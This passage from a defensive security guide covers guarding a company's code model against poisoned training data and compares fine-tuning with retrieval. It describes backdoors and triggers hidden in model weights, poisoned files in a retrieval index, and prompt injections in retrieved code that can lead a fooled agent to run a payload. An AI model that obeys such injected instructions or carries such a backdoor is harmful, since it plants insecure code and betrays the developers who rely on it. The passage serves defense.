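9. Have people read a large sample of the training files, which can take weeks.

The cheap controls come first because they limit what an attacker can reach and make the later work easier. The third item is also urgent, because nobody can recreate an exact training set a year later from repositories that have since changed. Scanning comes late because most downloads from reputable makers are probably clean. A company that downloads adapters from unknown uploaders should scan much earlier or stop using those adapters.

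The list omits pre-merge checks because a company needs them even without a code model. A company that lacks them should add them first. A company that uses coding agents should also isolate them before doing any work on the training data, because agents can run a payload before anyone reviews it. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), advises limiting in advance what a fooled agent can reach.

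### Supplying internal code without fine-tuning

A company can also leave the model unchanged and give it internal code as context. In this approach, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds files related to a developer's request in the company's repositories and adds them to the prompt. The search often uses a vector database, which stores pieces of text as lists of numbers so that a program can find similar pieces. OWASP recommends keeping user-supplied information in such a database because staff can then change the information without retraining the model.

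Internal code then can't plant a backdoor in the weights. Once staff delete a poisoned file from the repository and the search index, it no longer affects new answers. They don't have to trace training files or repair a model, but they still have to look for code the model wrote while the file was there.

A backdoor in the base weights could still respond to a trigger in the retrieved code, such as a formatting style, so the company has to check the weights as carefully as before.

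A single bad file can also do more damage through retrieval than through fine-tuning, because fine-tuning attacks generally need a number of poisoned examples. With retrieval, one insecure function can serve as a template for new code whenever the search finds it. To make that happen more often, an attacker could fill the file with terms that developers often search for. But the effect is limited to requests that retrieve the file, whereas a fine-tuned model carries what it has learned into every session.

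Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so retrieved files can also contain prompt injections. The index therefore needs the same admission rules and static analysis as a training set, and an agent that reads from it needs tight limits on its tools.

Retrieval makes prompts longer and answers slower, and the model may follow the company's coding habits less closely than it would after training. The company can measure the difference by running the same 100 past tasks on the unchanged model with retrieval and on the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model is only slightly better, retrieval is the safer choice, especially for a small team. If fine-tuning helps a lot, the company can train on a small set of carefully reviewed code and use retrieval for the rest.
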